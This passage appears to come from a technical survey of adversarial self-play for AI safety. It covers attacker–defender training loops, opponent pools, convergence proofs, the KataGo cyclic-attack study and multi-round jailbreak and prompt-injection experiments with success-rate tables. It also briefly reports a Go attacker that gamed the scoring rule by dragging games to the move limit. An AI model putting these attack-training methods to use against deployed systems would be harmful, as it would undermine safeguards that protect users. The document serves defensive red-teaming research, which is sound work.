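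If the two sides take turns, so that the attacker responds to the defender's new x instead of its old one, their distance from the equilibrium stays within about 5% of its starting value. They then circle the equilibrium indefinitely, without the growing swings that might alert an operator.

The toy game leaves out most of what makes language models hard to train. It has no noise, successful attacks are never scarce, and the defender can't learn to tell harmful stories from harmless ones. It also can't show forgetting, because each side has only one parameter. The game shows why an anchor can stabilise a loop, but not how large the KL coefficient should be.

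### Latest strategy and average strategy

A loop can converge on average while its latest models keep cycling. In rock-paper-scissors, players that only beat their predecessors never settle, but over time they play each move a third of the time, which is the equilibrium. In the toy game without a pull, a pair that starts at distance 1 is 1.64 from the equilibrium after 100 steps, while the average of its positions is only 0.26 away. (The average goes wrong too if the spiral runs long enough. After 1,000 steps it is about 1.45 away.)

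Many guarantees in game theory apply only to the average, which here means choosing a saved model at random for each contest. This works for attackers, because a team can keep and use many of them, but it is much less useful for defenders. In the cycling cross-play matrix described earlier, choosing randomly among the three saved defenders would limit every attacker to a 33% success rate. At least one of ten independent attempts would still succeed about 98% of the time, so a developer needs the latest defender to be good by itself.

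Averaging the weights of successive models, as Paulus and colleagues do, produces a single new model whose behaviour may not match the average behaviour of the originals.

### How to choose past opponents

Fictitious play, the oldest of these methods, trains each new player against the opponent's whole history, weighting every past version equally. In rock-paper-scissors, if the history starts with one rock and the player switches to the new move whenever two are equally good, the moves are rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, then three rocks, three papers and so on. The player still cycles, but the three moves' counts never differ by more than two, so each move's share approaches a third.

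Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) let the strength of past opponents determine how often each one appears. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Start with one model on each side and measure the results of their contests.
2. From the table of results, calculate a probability for each saved model.
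3. Train a new model on each side against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
4. Add the new models to the collection, play the missing contests, and return to step 2.

The rule in step 2 can vary. Giving the latest opponent all the probability reproduces the ordinary alternating loop, and equal probabilities reproduce fictitious play. A third option is the Nash equilibrium of the table, which brings back old opponents only when they are still useful. For the cycling matrix described earlier, it gives each of the three attackers a third of the contests. For the matrix that showed steady progress, it gives the newest attacker all of them, because that attacker does best against every defender.

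Lanctot and colleagues warn that training against an equilibrium can leave a model unprepared for strategies outside it, so they give every saved model a minimum probability of γ divided by the number of models. With three attackers and γ = 0.3, each gets at least 10%. Step 3 also has to find a good response to the mixture, which reinforcement learning may fail to do against a hardened defender. Even with perfect responses, the method may have to list every strategy before it reaches equilibrium, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, and a language model has too many possible attacks to list.

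Larger games show why the choice of probabilities matters. Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, ran both methods on versions of rock-paper-scissors with 3 and 1,000 strategies and measured the KL divergence from the equilibrium. Fictitious play ended at 0.00002 with three strategies and 5.97 with a thousand, while PSRO ended at 0.0007 and 0.001. Fictitious play needs many rounds to try a thousand strategies, so the fixed budget probably hurt its result, but a red-teaming loop with a few dozen rounds has the same limitation.

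The hall of fame, which Rosin and Belew introduced for evolutionary algorithms in 1997, is simpler and needs no table of results. The algorithm saves the best player from each generation, and new players face a sample of these champions as well as current opponents. However, a saved champion may be weak by later standards, or may win in the same way as the previous one.

AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, chose opponents by how often the current player beat them. Its main players spent 35% of their games against current main players, 50% against past players in the league, and 15% against past opponents that had exposed a weakness. If x is the share of games the current player wins against an opponent, the weight on that opponent can be x(1 − x), which favours even contests, or (1 − x)², which favours opponents that usually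 win. For a defender that beats three saved attackers 95%, 50% and 10% of the time, the weights give these shares:

| | Defender wins | Equal shares | x(1 − x) | (1 − x)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 95% | 33% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Attacker 2 | 50% | 33% | 65% | 24% |
| Attacker 3 | 10% | 33% | 23% | 76% |
| Informative defender groups | – | 63% | 81% | 67% |

The last row assumes groups of 8 and equally difficult attacks from each attacker. GRPO training gets the most signal from evenly matched contests, while the squared weight concentrates training on the defender's worst weakness. AlphaStar used weights that favoured hard opponents for its main players, and x(1 − x) for players that were losing too often to learn.

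Both weights fall to zero when the defender wins every time, which makes cycles harder to prevent. With the squared weight, attacker 1 would appear in about two of every thousand contests. If the defender forgot how to resist it, the code would keep using the old 95% for a long time before detecting the change.

AlphaStar's league also included exploiters, which were trained to find weaknesses in the main players rather than to play well in general. Adding them to the collection gave the main players opponents that ordinary self-play might never have produced. The red-teaming equivalent would be to train a new attacker from scratch against the current defender, then save it as an opponent for later training.

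### Memory without variety

*An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early language experiment that combined a memory of past attacks with repeated restarts. A classifier learned to tell human replies from machine-written ones, while a dialogue model learned to write replies that the classifier would mistake for human.

The attacker started each turn from its original weights, because early attackers had learned to win with ungrammatical text and were hard to train out of it. The classifier was then trained on the attacks from every turn so far. Training stopped only when the classifier's accuracy was high enough on each turn's attacks separately, or when it ran out of steps. This rule is stricter than one based on average accuracy, which could hide one attack that the classifier no longer caught among many that it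 still did.

| Version | Reset and memory | Measures to vary the attacks | Accuracy on the worst set of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | 85.3% |
| No reset or memory | No | Yes | 41.0% |
| No added variety | Yes | No | 35.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. The experiment removed reset and memory together, so we can't tell which one mattered more. In the last row, which has no measures to vary the attacks, adding reset and memory didn't improve the results. The attackers had found one pattern that worked in almost any conversation, so the attacks stored in memory were much alike. The improvement was also smaller on outside attackers. On sampled replies from GPT-3, the full method was 62.6% accurate, compared with 58.9% for the version without reset or memory.

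Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, applied PSRO to red-teaming language models. They built a collection of attackers and used Nash solvers and fictitious play to calculate how to mix them, including a measure of attack diversity in the calculation. The diversity measure addresses a collapse they documented in an attacker trained against a fixed target, where 54.7% of the attacks were about stealing and 23.1% about killing.

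Ma and colleagues also argue that red teaming has the "spinning top" structure from game theory, in which players of middling skill have many strategies that beat each other in cycles and the best players have few. A loop that keeps only its latest models could cycle among the middling strategies, while a varied collection forces new models to beat all of them at once and so improve. They prove convergence to an approximate equilibrium. The closeness of the approximation depends on how well each new model responds to the mixture of opponents, so the guarantee is weakest when the attacker has stopped learning.

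### What past attackers add for agents

Wang and colleagues built ARLAS to train web agents against prompt injection. The attacker plants text in a web page to make the agent leak a user's private data. In each iteration, the agent faces attackers drawn with equal probability from all iterations so far. The attacker faces only the latest agent, because Wang and colleagues wanted it to look for new attacks instead of repeating ones that work only on outdated agents.

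The agent was trained on one set of web tasks and tested on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark. The starting model was Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, and the ± figures are standard errors over three runs.

| Training | ASR on AgentDojo | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| ARLAS | 5.4% ± 0.1 | 25.8% ± 0.1 |
| ARLAS against the latest attacker only | 6.6% ± 0.1 | 23.5% ± 1.5 |
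| SPAG, also without past attackers | 5.4% ± 0.0 | 26.2% ± 1.0 |

Removing past attackers from ARLAS eliminated its benefit on this test. But SPAG, an older self-play method that Wang and colleagues adapted to the same task, matched ARLAS without using past attackers, though its different learning objective may explain that result. Few attacks succeeded to begin with, so the test could show only small differences between the methods.

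Drawing past attackers with equal probability in each iteration favors the earliest ones. Over 15 iterations, the agent trains against the first attacker for all of the first iteration, half of the second, a third of the third and so on, or about 3.3 iterations in total. It trains against the last attacker for only one fifteenth of an iteration. The first attacker, probably the weakest, therefore gets about 50 times as much training time as the last.

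*CoER* trains both the attacker and the defender against past opponents. Of the contests that include an attack, 40% match the current attacker with the current defender, 25% match past attackers with the current defender, 25% match the current attacker with past defenders, and 10% use fixed attack templates. Only the current models learn. The training code keeps four past models loaded for each side and checks whether to replace them every 20 updates.

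In the experiment below, neither side, one side or both trained against past opponents. The second and third columns, calculated from the published shares, show the proportion of attacked contests from which each model learned. The last column shows the attacker's success against the original, untrained agent.

| Who faces past opponents | Attacker learns from | Defender learns from | Defender's ASR | Tasks completed safely | Attacker's success |
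|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 100% | 28.5% | 51.7% | 57.4% |
| Defender | 40% | 100% | 28.0% | 52.1% | 58.2% |
| Attacker | 90% | 50% | 27.5% | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Both | 65% | 75% | 26.4% | 54.1% | 65.7% |

Training against past attackers barely helped the defender when the attacker trained against only the latest defender. The attacker gained more from training against past defenders, which is evidence against pairing it only with the latest agent, as ARLAS does. The version in which both models trained against past opponents did best, even though each model learned from fewer contests than in the version without past opponents. But each row is a single training run, and the first and last rows differ in ASR by 25 cases out of 1,187. Another run could easily change the order of the middle rows.

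The saved attackers were more useful after the loop had ended. *CoER* ran them against two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and fine-tuned the defender on the runs in which those models finished the task safely. The defender's ASR was then 0.25%, compared with 9.0% when the demonstrations came from runs under fixed attacks. However, the test attacker came from the same training loop. Against attacks written by GPT-5.4, the final stage lowered the ASR only from 15.8% to 14.1%. The near-zero ASR may therefore largely reflect the defender's training against the loop's own attackers.

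### Saving prompts instead of models

A loop can also save the attacks themselves, as Yun and colleagues do in *Active Attacks*. *DACE* keeps a pool of successful prompts and estimates how dangerous each one still is:

threat = (1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

Here s is the number of times the prompt has succeeded and f is the number of times it has failed. A new prompt starts with s = 1 and f = 0, so its estimate is 0.67. At the start of each round, the code multiplies both counts by 0.9 to reduce the influence of old results. To choose prompts for training, it draws a random value from each prompt's range of plausible threat levels and picks the prompts with the highest values. Prompts with few recent tests have a wide range, so they are sometimes chosen even if their estimate is low.

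The code deletes a prompt when its estimate is below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2. If the defender resists a new prompt in the next two rounds, the success count s falls to 0.81, the failure count f reaches 1.9 and the estimate drops to 0.38, so the code deletes the prompt. This keeps training focused on current threats, but the defender could later forget how to resist an attack it has just learned to resist. A pool meant to prevent cycling should therefore keep copies of deleted prompts for testing.

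*DACE* also rewards the attacker for covering a grid of 120 combinations of risk category and attack style. In the last 15 training steps, its attacker used 88% of the grid and MAGIC's used 46%, but both used some combinations more often than others. By the paper's entropy measure, *DACE*'s attacker was about as varied as one that used 32 combinations equally often, and MAGIC's as one that used 29. The final pool was as varied as 74 equally used combinations. Most of the extra variety was therefore in the pool, which was built up over many rounds. At any one time, *DACE*'s attacker was only slightly more varied than MAGIC's.

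Prompts take little storage or compute to save and replay, but they can't adapt. A saved attacker can write new attacks for new requests, and in *CoER* it can respond to what the agent has just done. A defender could learn to recognise the exact wording of stored prompts and still fail when an old attacker applies the same idea to a new request.

### What a collection costs

The main drawback is usually the compute required. *CoER* used 56 graphics processors (GPUs) for its loop: 16 to train the two current models, 24 to run them and 16 to run past opponents. Half of the contests that involved an attack included a past model, which was not updated. PSRO can require more compute because each new model must learn its response from scratch, including basic skills that earlier models already had. Lanctot and colleagues save time by training a fixed number of generations in parallel, against slightly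 outdated copies of each other.

Storage is a smaller problem. A 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a hundred attackers would take 1.4 terabytes. A low-rank adapter with 1% as many parameters takes 140 megabytes.

Old opponents also become less useful as the defender improves. *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) notes that every defender update makes part of the attack population obsolete, and treats this as a benefit because it pushes the search towards new attacks. In a loop that trains against saved attackers, though, a growing share of contests would be certain wins for the defender, which give GRPO no learning signal. Occasional tests would show whether any old attacks work again, and would avoid using much training on them.

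A large collection of past attackers can also contain only one strategy. In the examples printed in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024), an attacker without a diversity reward turns unrelated starting prompts into almost the same question about concealing a crime. Saving that attacker every ten steps would produce many checkpoints that all use essentially the same attack. The cross-play matrix can reveal this, because attackers that share a trick tend to succeed against the same defenders on the same requests.

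### Which checkpoints to keep

No one has tested a complete set of rules for language models. The rules here follow from the experiments and calculations above, and their numbers are starting points.

1. Save the attacker at the end of each of its turns, and also whenever it does best against a fixed set of outside models. The final version may not be the strongest. Between steps 150 and 300 of MAGIC's training, its attacker's average success on four models outside the loop fell from 43.9% to 14.3%, below the 33.5% of an untrained attacker. A team that kept only the last version would have lost the better one.

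2. Keep an attacker in the training pool if it breaks a defender on requests where no other saved attacker succeeds. If eight of ten attackers break the same 30 requests and the other two break ten different ones each, three attackers cover everything. Keep the strongest of the eight and both of the others.

3. Move beaten attackers out of the training pool, but don't delete them. Every few rounds, run each of them against the current defender on the same fixed requests. With 100 attempts each, 20 stored attackers need 2,000 contests, enough to notice a success rate that has risen from 5% to 20%. Any attacker that recovers goes back into the pool. *CoER* scores a past model only from the contests it plays, so the score of an unloaded model goes out of date, and the code could overlook an old attack that had begun to work again.

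4. Give the current attacker about half of the defender's contests. Divide 40% among the pool by x(1 − x), and spread the last 10% equally so that no attacker disappears completely. If one attacker wins nearly every contest, an easier version of the same attack may help more.

5. Save fewer defenders than attackers, and choose ones that fail in different ways. They give the attacker practice against varied behaviour, but it should still spend most of its contests on the current defender. Otherwise it can collect reward for attacks that no longer matter.

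6. Keep at least one attacker from each distinct strategy out of training altogether, and use it for the held-out tests. Once a saved attacker is in the pool, a low success rate may show only that the defender remembers it.

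## What multi-round experiments show about convergence

Papers on adversarial loops often say that training converged. This can mean any of three things:

- Settled curves: the success rates and rewards logged during training stop changing.
- Resistance to past attackers: the current defender beats every attacker saved from earlier rounds.
- Resistance to new attackers: the defender also beats attackers from outside the loop, including ones trained against the finished model.

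A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it resists new attackers, which is the most resource-intensive of the three to test. Reward curves that level off are poor evidence of this resistance. In AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues' reward curves leveled off after about 500 steps, but their defenders still gave harmful replies to about a quarter of the DAN jailbreaks.

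### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove in the Self-RedTeam paper that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the reward model will score the defender's reply to any prompt as safe. The reward model gives the defender −1 for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and the attacker's reward is the negative of that score.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender answers some prompt unsafely at equilibrium. An attacker that always sent that prompt would limit the defender's score to −1, and the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's average score is −1. But the defender could get at least zero by refusing everything. Since it would gain by changing its strategy alone, the two sides were not at equilibrium.

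Liu and colleagues say that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not show that training reaches one. The guarantee is weaker if training only gets close. Suppose neither side can gain more than ε by changing alone. The defender's average reward is then at least −ε, because refusing everything would earn zero or more. Its expected reward on any single prompt can be at most ε below that average, so it is at least −2ε. If safe replies score exactly zero, the defender could still answer the worst prompt unsafely with probability 2ε. At ε = 0.01 that is 2% per attempt, and someone who sent the prompt 100 times would succeed at least once about 87% of the time. A team can't calculate ε from its training logs, because that requires the best possible attack on the current defender.

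The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but language models usually sample their replies. Wen and colleagues point out that the theorem then guarantees safety only on average. If safe replies to a prompt earn 0.5 and unsafe ones earn −1, a defender that answers unsafely 10% of the time still averages 0.35. Their own theorem for MAGIC avoids this problem by assuming a stricter equilibrium, called subgame perfect, in which the defender gives a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This is a strong assumption because the defender gets training feedback only on the prompts it receives.

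Another premise is that a plain refusal scores zero. The proof needs slightly less than this: a refusal must never score below zero, and a harmful answer always must. Self-RedTeam's actual reward has two parts. The defender gains h for a harmless reply and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f for refusing a prompt that the judge calls harmful or answering one that the judge calls harmless, and loses f for doing the opposite. Adding the parts gives:

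| | Defender refuses | Defender answers safely | Defender answers harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge calls the prompt harmful | h + f | h − f | −h − f |
| Judge calls the prompt harmless | h − f | h + f | −h + f |

Both conditions hold only if h is larger than f. If the two are equal, a harmful answer to a prompt that has fooled the judge earns zero, the same as a refusal. If f is larger, the harmful answer earns more than the refusal. An attacker that disguises a harmful seed this well does lose its reward for faithfulness, because the judge no longer puts the rewritten prompt in the same class as the seed.

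The reward model also has to judge replies correctly. If it scores some kind of harmful reply as safe, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender gets no penalty for giving it, so an equilibrium can leave the weakness in place. Liu and colleagues trained one model with the WildGuard judge and another with Qwen3Guard, then tested both using WildGuard. The model trained with Qwen3Guard did better on 8 of 11 measures, which is some evidence that their results don't come from overfitting to a single judge, though both judges could miss the same kinds of harm.

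Finally, the theorem requires a zero-sum game, and Self-RedTeam's extra rewards for format and faithfulness are not zero-sum. Liu and colleagues reinterpret these rewards as constraints on which strategies each side may use. Among other things, the attacker must stay capable of writing harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They conclude that the theorem then applies unchanged, but its proof depends on the defender being free to refuse everything, which the constraints forbid. Assuming that some permitted defender refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one could repair the proof, but that is close to assuming that the goal of the training is achievable. The guarantee would also cover only attackers that obey the constraints, and people attacking a released model don't have to.

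Paulus and colleagues instead show theoretically that AdvGame has only one equilibrium for training to approach. The result assumes unrestricted tabular policies, which can set the probability of every reply to every prompt separately. A neural network can't do this, because changing its weights to alter one reply alters others too.

If a defender did have that freedom, training on some prompts would reveal nothing about its behaviour on the rest. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*. If a model's behaviour can vary independently across situations, training it on fixed refusals does not determine what it does once it has begun to comply. Two models can have the same training loss even though one always returns to refusing and the other never does. Any resistance to unseen attacks therefore comes from how a real network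 generalises, which has to be measured experimentally.

### Training both sides or only one

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the attacker alone against a fixed defender. They used GPT-4o to sort the attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker trained alone used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacks. The self-play attacks were as varied as an even mix of 4.6 tactics, compared with 1.9 for the attacker trained alone. They were also 17.8% more varied in meaning, as measured by embeddings. The attacker trained alone kept a high success rate, but its rewrites increasingly lost the intent of the seed.

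They also trained the defender alone on a fixed set of attacks. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B:

| Training | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | HarmBench ASR | Disguised harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
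| Defender only, with fine-tuning | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with fine-tuning | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

The fine-tuning in the last two rows uses the original model's own answers to harmless requests and restores general usefulness. Without this fine-tuning, self-play's ASR on WildJailbreak is roughly half that of defender-only training. The advantage is smaller with fine-tuning and disappears on DAN. Self-play without fine-tuning took 44% to 48% longer than training the defender alone.

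The training curves made the defender trained alone look better than the self-play defender. It quickly became almost perfectly harmless on its fixed attacks, and it scored higher on refusing correctly. An operator who chose the method whose curves settled sooner would have picked the less robust model.

Self-play's gains were smaller against X-Teaming, an outside attack that plans over several turns. X-Teaming succeeded 76% of the time against the original 14-billion-parameter model and 66% against the trained one. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 88% and 80%. PAIR's success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model fell by about half, from 21.8% to 10.8%.

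Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC's attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 harmful requests, and concluded from this cross-play matrix that the game had stabilised at an equilibrium. But the matrix would also look stable if the attacker had lost its skills, and by step 300 MAGIC's attacker was doing worse than an untrained one on models outside the loop. The trained defender also remained vulnerable to outside attacks. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds its own library of strategies, succeeded 54.7% of the time against it, down from 75.0%, and X-Teaming succeeded 85.4% of the time, down from 94.9%.

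### Nine rounds of Go

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested all three kinds of convergence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, using KataGo, then the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The number of search steps, called visits, sets how much computation goes into each move, and the program plays at a superhuman level with about 64 visits or more.

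In 2023, a team that included most of the same researchers trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, although amateurs could beat the attacker. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then captured the whole ring. A person can stop this cyclic attack by capturing the group inside the ring first.

Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training, starting from that attacker and that version of KataGo. In each round, the defender trained until its results against the latest attacker levelled off, playing 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the new defender.

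With at least 16 visits, each defender generally beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The attackers generally beat all earlier defenders. A cycling loop would not produce this pattern. However, the defender's training data always included games from every previous round, so it kept practising against old attacks. Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned this, but they think it probably helped. The defender's results are therefore evidence that a loop that keeps data from earlier rounds can avoid cycling, but they are weaker evidence about the many language-model loops that train only against the latest opponent. The attackers' data from earlier rounds dropped out of training, and they still beat the old defenders.

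Resistance to past attackers did not bring resistance to new ones. Tseng and colleagues attacked the ninth defender with the ninth attacker, which no defender had trained against, and with two attackers trained separately from the loop:

| Attacker | Training compute, relative to the defender's | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth attacker from the loop | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
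| Ninth attacker from the loop | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| First new attacker | just under 5% | 512 | 81% |
| First new attacker | just under 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| Second new attacker | 9% | 512 | 91% |
| Second new attacker | 9% | 4,096 | 5% |

(The compute figures include the earlier models that each side started from, and the defender's also includes the attackers it trained against.)

The first new attacker is the most informative. It started from an early version of the 2023 attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and it never trained against the defenders from rounds one to eight, but it still learned a cyclic attack. At 256 visits, it won more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the 2023 attacker learned to exploit the undefended KataGo.

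The loop did make attacks less successful. At 4,096 visits, the 2023 attacker had won nearly every game against the undefended program, while the two new attackers lost nearly every game against the defended one. The new attackers had stopped improving, but this is weak evidence that no better attack exists, because the 2023 attacker had also stalled for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved. The original KataGo won 66% of games against the ninth defender, which suggests that hardening had weakened the defender's ordinary play.

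All nine attackers in the loop used cyclic attacks, which differed in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. A person would see these as the same trick and answer them all the same way. The defender seems to have learned an answer to each version but not the general rule.

Two other defences failed in a similar way. KataGo's developer had been adding positions from known attacks to the program's training since December 2022. Against the May 2024 version, an attacker with 9% of the defender's compute won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer. An attacker given further training against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so the weakness is not specific to convolutional networks.

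### How the Go attackers kept up, and when they got stuck

The attackers needed a curriculum, and the defender's visit count set the difficulty. An attacker began against a defender with few visits, and the number doubled each time the attacker's win rate passed a threshold. The threshold was usually 75%, but it rose to 90% at high visit counts, where games took more compute and it was more efficient to learn more from the lower-visit games first.

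In the early rounds, attackers practised on half-trained versions of the defender before facing the finished one. This failed in round four, when the attacker moved from a half-trained defender with 128 search visits to the finished one with 64. Its win rate dropped to 3% and showed no sign of rising, and more practice on the half-trained defender brought it only to 5%. Starting against the finished defender at 4 visits worked better, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that doing this from the outset would have saved 420 GPU-days. Reducing the defender's search without changing its weights lets the attacker practise on the network it will eventually have to beat. For a reasoning model, the nearest equivalent might be a shorter limit on its reasoning.

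Bad measurement could also disrupt the curriculum. While training an attacker outside the nine-round loop, the code raised the difficulty too early because an unrepresentative sample of games distorted the win rate, and the team had to go back from 1,024 visits to 256. Another attacker learned to drag games out to the move limit, where the code scored the unfinished position. At one point, 59% of its games ended this way. Counting those games as losses reduced the share to 22%, and a penalty worse than any normal loss eliminated them.

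The attackers in rounds five, six and eight got stuck at low visit counts in their curricula, and two of the three had trained only briefly. They did poorly against their own defenders at 16 visits or more, which made those defenders look robust. But the ninth attacker trained for longer and beat all three defenders, even at 4,096 visits. If the team had stopped after round eight, its latest defender would have beaten past attackers and seemed to withstand the newest one too.

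Across the nine rounds, the attackers used 5,114 GPU-days and the defenders 282, a ratio of about 18 to 1. A loop that gives both sides equal compute may give the attacker far too little. The attackers' compute fluctuated between rounds rather than rising steadily: 238 GPU-days in round one, 1,195 in round four, 308 in round eight and 1,005 in round nine. The team stopped training for different reasons in different rounds, so these figures don't measure how hard each defender was to break.

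### Language-model runs of three or more rounds

Several teams have since run loops of at least three rounds on language models. Among the longest, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* reports 12-round runs, and *EvoDefense* (2026) tests a black-box defence after up to ten rounds. The table leaves out loops whose progress is reported mainly by training step, such as MAGIC and Self-RedTeam.

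| Run | Defender | Rounds | Attacks used to test it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tseng and colleagues | KataGo | 9 | Attackers from the loop and two new ones | Beat past attackers, lost 81% of games to a new one at 512 visits |
| *Attacker Diversity Reduction* | Phi-4-mini | 12 | The loop's own attacker | Attacks became more successful and less varied |
| Akhondzadeh and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 14B | 5 | Same methods as in training, new requests | ASR fell from 100% to 14% |
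| Akhondzadeh and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B | 7 | Same methods as in training, new requests | ASR fell from 100% to 8% |
| *EvoDefense* | Several, including 7B and 8B models | Up to 10 | Existing attack methods | Most of the gain came by round two |
| Markasserithodi and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B | 3 | Five methods kept out of training | Average harm score fell by 76% |
| Dai and colleagues | Qwen2-VL, 7B | 3 | Fixed benchmarks | ASR on MM-SafetyBench fell from 67.3% to 3.0% |
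| Stanford student report | Qwen, 1.5B | 4 | The loop's own attacker | No successes in the last two cycles |

Only the Go study tested its final defender against newly trained attackers. The language-model results mostly show steady gains against known attacks, which are useful but don't establish robustness to new ones.

Some of the best results come from Akhondzadeh and colleagues. In each round, they ran a set of automated attack methods against the current model. They then trained it to respond to an attacked request as a frozen copy of itself would respond to the same request without the attack. The ASR in the table is the share of 100 test requests for which at least one attack method succeeded. On Qwen, it fell in every round they fully tested. But the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered also fell, from 84.0% to 31.2% on Qwen and from 80.0% to 44.0% on Llama.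 Qwen refused 68% of harmless requests that used a word with a second, violent meaning, up from 8%. Some of the fall in ASR may therefore come from the model refusing more requests in general.

They also forced the model to begin its reply with the opening words of a harmful answer, which resembles a new attack. Their Qwen model often returned to refusing. A model trained with a rival defence, distributional adversarial training (DAT), refused almost every time without the forced opening, but gave no direct refusals once the opening was eight tokens long. In 100,000 replies to plain harmful requests, the DAT model had given the same reply 99.7% of the time. A near-zero ASR can thus mean that the model has learned to begin with a particular sentence but has learned little about how to continue from a different opening.

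In *EvoDefense*, PAIR's ASR against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 8.1% after one round to 2.8% after two. After that the results levelled off or fluctuated. AutoDAN-Turbo's ASR on the same model was 4.4% after rounds one and two and 6.6% after round five. If the test used 320 requests, which would fit these percentages, the rise is only seven more successful requests and could easily be chance rather than the start of a cycle.

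The 12-round runs show what shorter ones can miss. *Attacker Diversity Reduction* measured how different the attacks on the same request were from each other, as a share of the variety in the untrained attacker's attacks:

| Run | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds | After 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108% | 67% | 63% |
| 2 | 84% | 77% | 61% |
| 3 | 79% | 79% | 63% |

Before training, the study defined a meaningful loss of variety as a confidence interval entirely below 75%, provided the attacks still worked. None of the three runs met this definition after four or eight rounds, but all did after twelve. In the first run, variety recovered from 66% to 83% within two attacker updates before falling again. Part of the decline reflects longer attacks, and comparing attacks of similar length gives a final variety of 68% to 72%. The runs ended because of budget limits, so they don't show where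 the decline would have stopped.

Three or four rounds are also too few to reveal most cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, the first repeat comes in round four, and it takes about three more rounds to see whether the pattern continues. A longer run would still miss the cycle if nobody tested the old attackers on the new defenders. Most of the language-model evidence comes from experiments that would not have detected cycling, so it can't rule cycling out.

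### How far the Go result carries over

The Go study itself gives reason for optimism. Each defence against a known attack took between 8 and 85 GPU-days, and the defender generally kept the defences it had learned. The bottleneck was finding attacks. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and they suggest looking for ways to produce varied attacks with less compute. This may be easier with language models, because an attacker can start with many styles of attack, as MAGIC's does.

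A language-model defender may also have two advantages over KataGo. It can always refuse, while a Go program has no move that is safe in every position. And because it was trained on human writing, it might learn a general rule, such as not obeying instructions found in a web page, instead of learning one variation at a time as KataGo did.

But Go was meant to be a favourable case. A player has only a limited set of legal moves, while an attacker can send a language model any text. The rules of Go decide who has won, so there is no fallible judge. Playing well and resisting attacks don't conflict in principle, whereas a language model that resists attacks by refusing too much is useless, and the XSTest results above suggest how much usefulness can be lost this way. KataGo was vulnerable despite its superhuman strength, so greater general ability alone may not make language models robust.

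The closest parallel in a production language model is GPT-5.6. It resisted GPT-Red, the OpenAI attacker it was trained against, but not attackers that Yin and colleagues trained separately. The comparison is less direct than in Go because the two teams tested different versions of the model on different kinds of injection.

The Go result is most useful for language models as a counterexample, because it shows that a defender can improve for nine rounds, beat every earlier attacker and still lose to a new one that took a twentieth as much compute to train. The study gives no reason to expect the same percentages for language models, where both the attacks and the defences are different.

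A more decisive experiment would run a language-model loop for ten or more rounds and save every model. After every few rounds, the team would train a new attacker against the current defender until it reached a fixed success rate, and record the compute used. If the required compute kept rising and the defender still answered harmless requests, the loop would be making progress towards general robustness. If the required compute levelled off, further rounds of the same training would probably add little, even if the curves had flattened.
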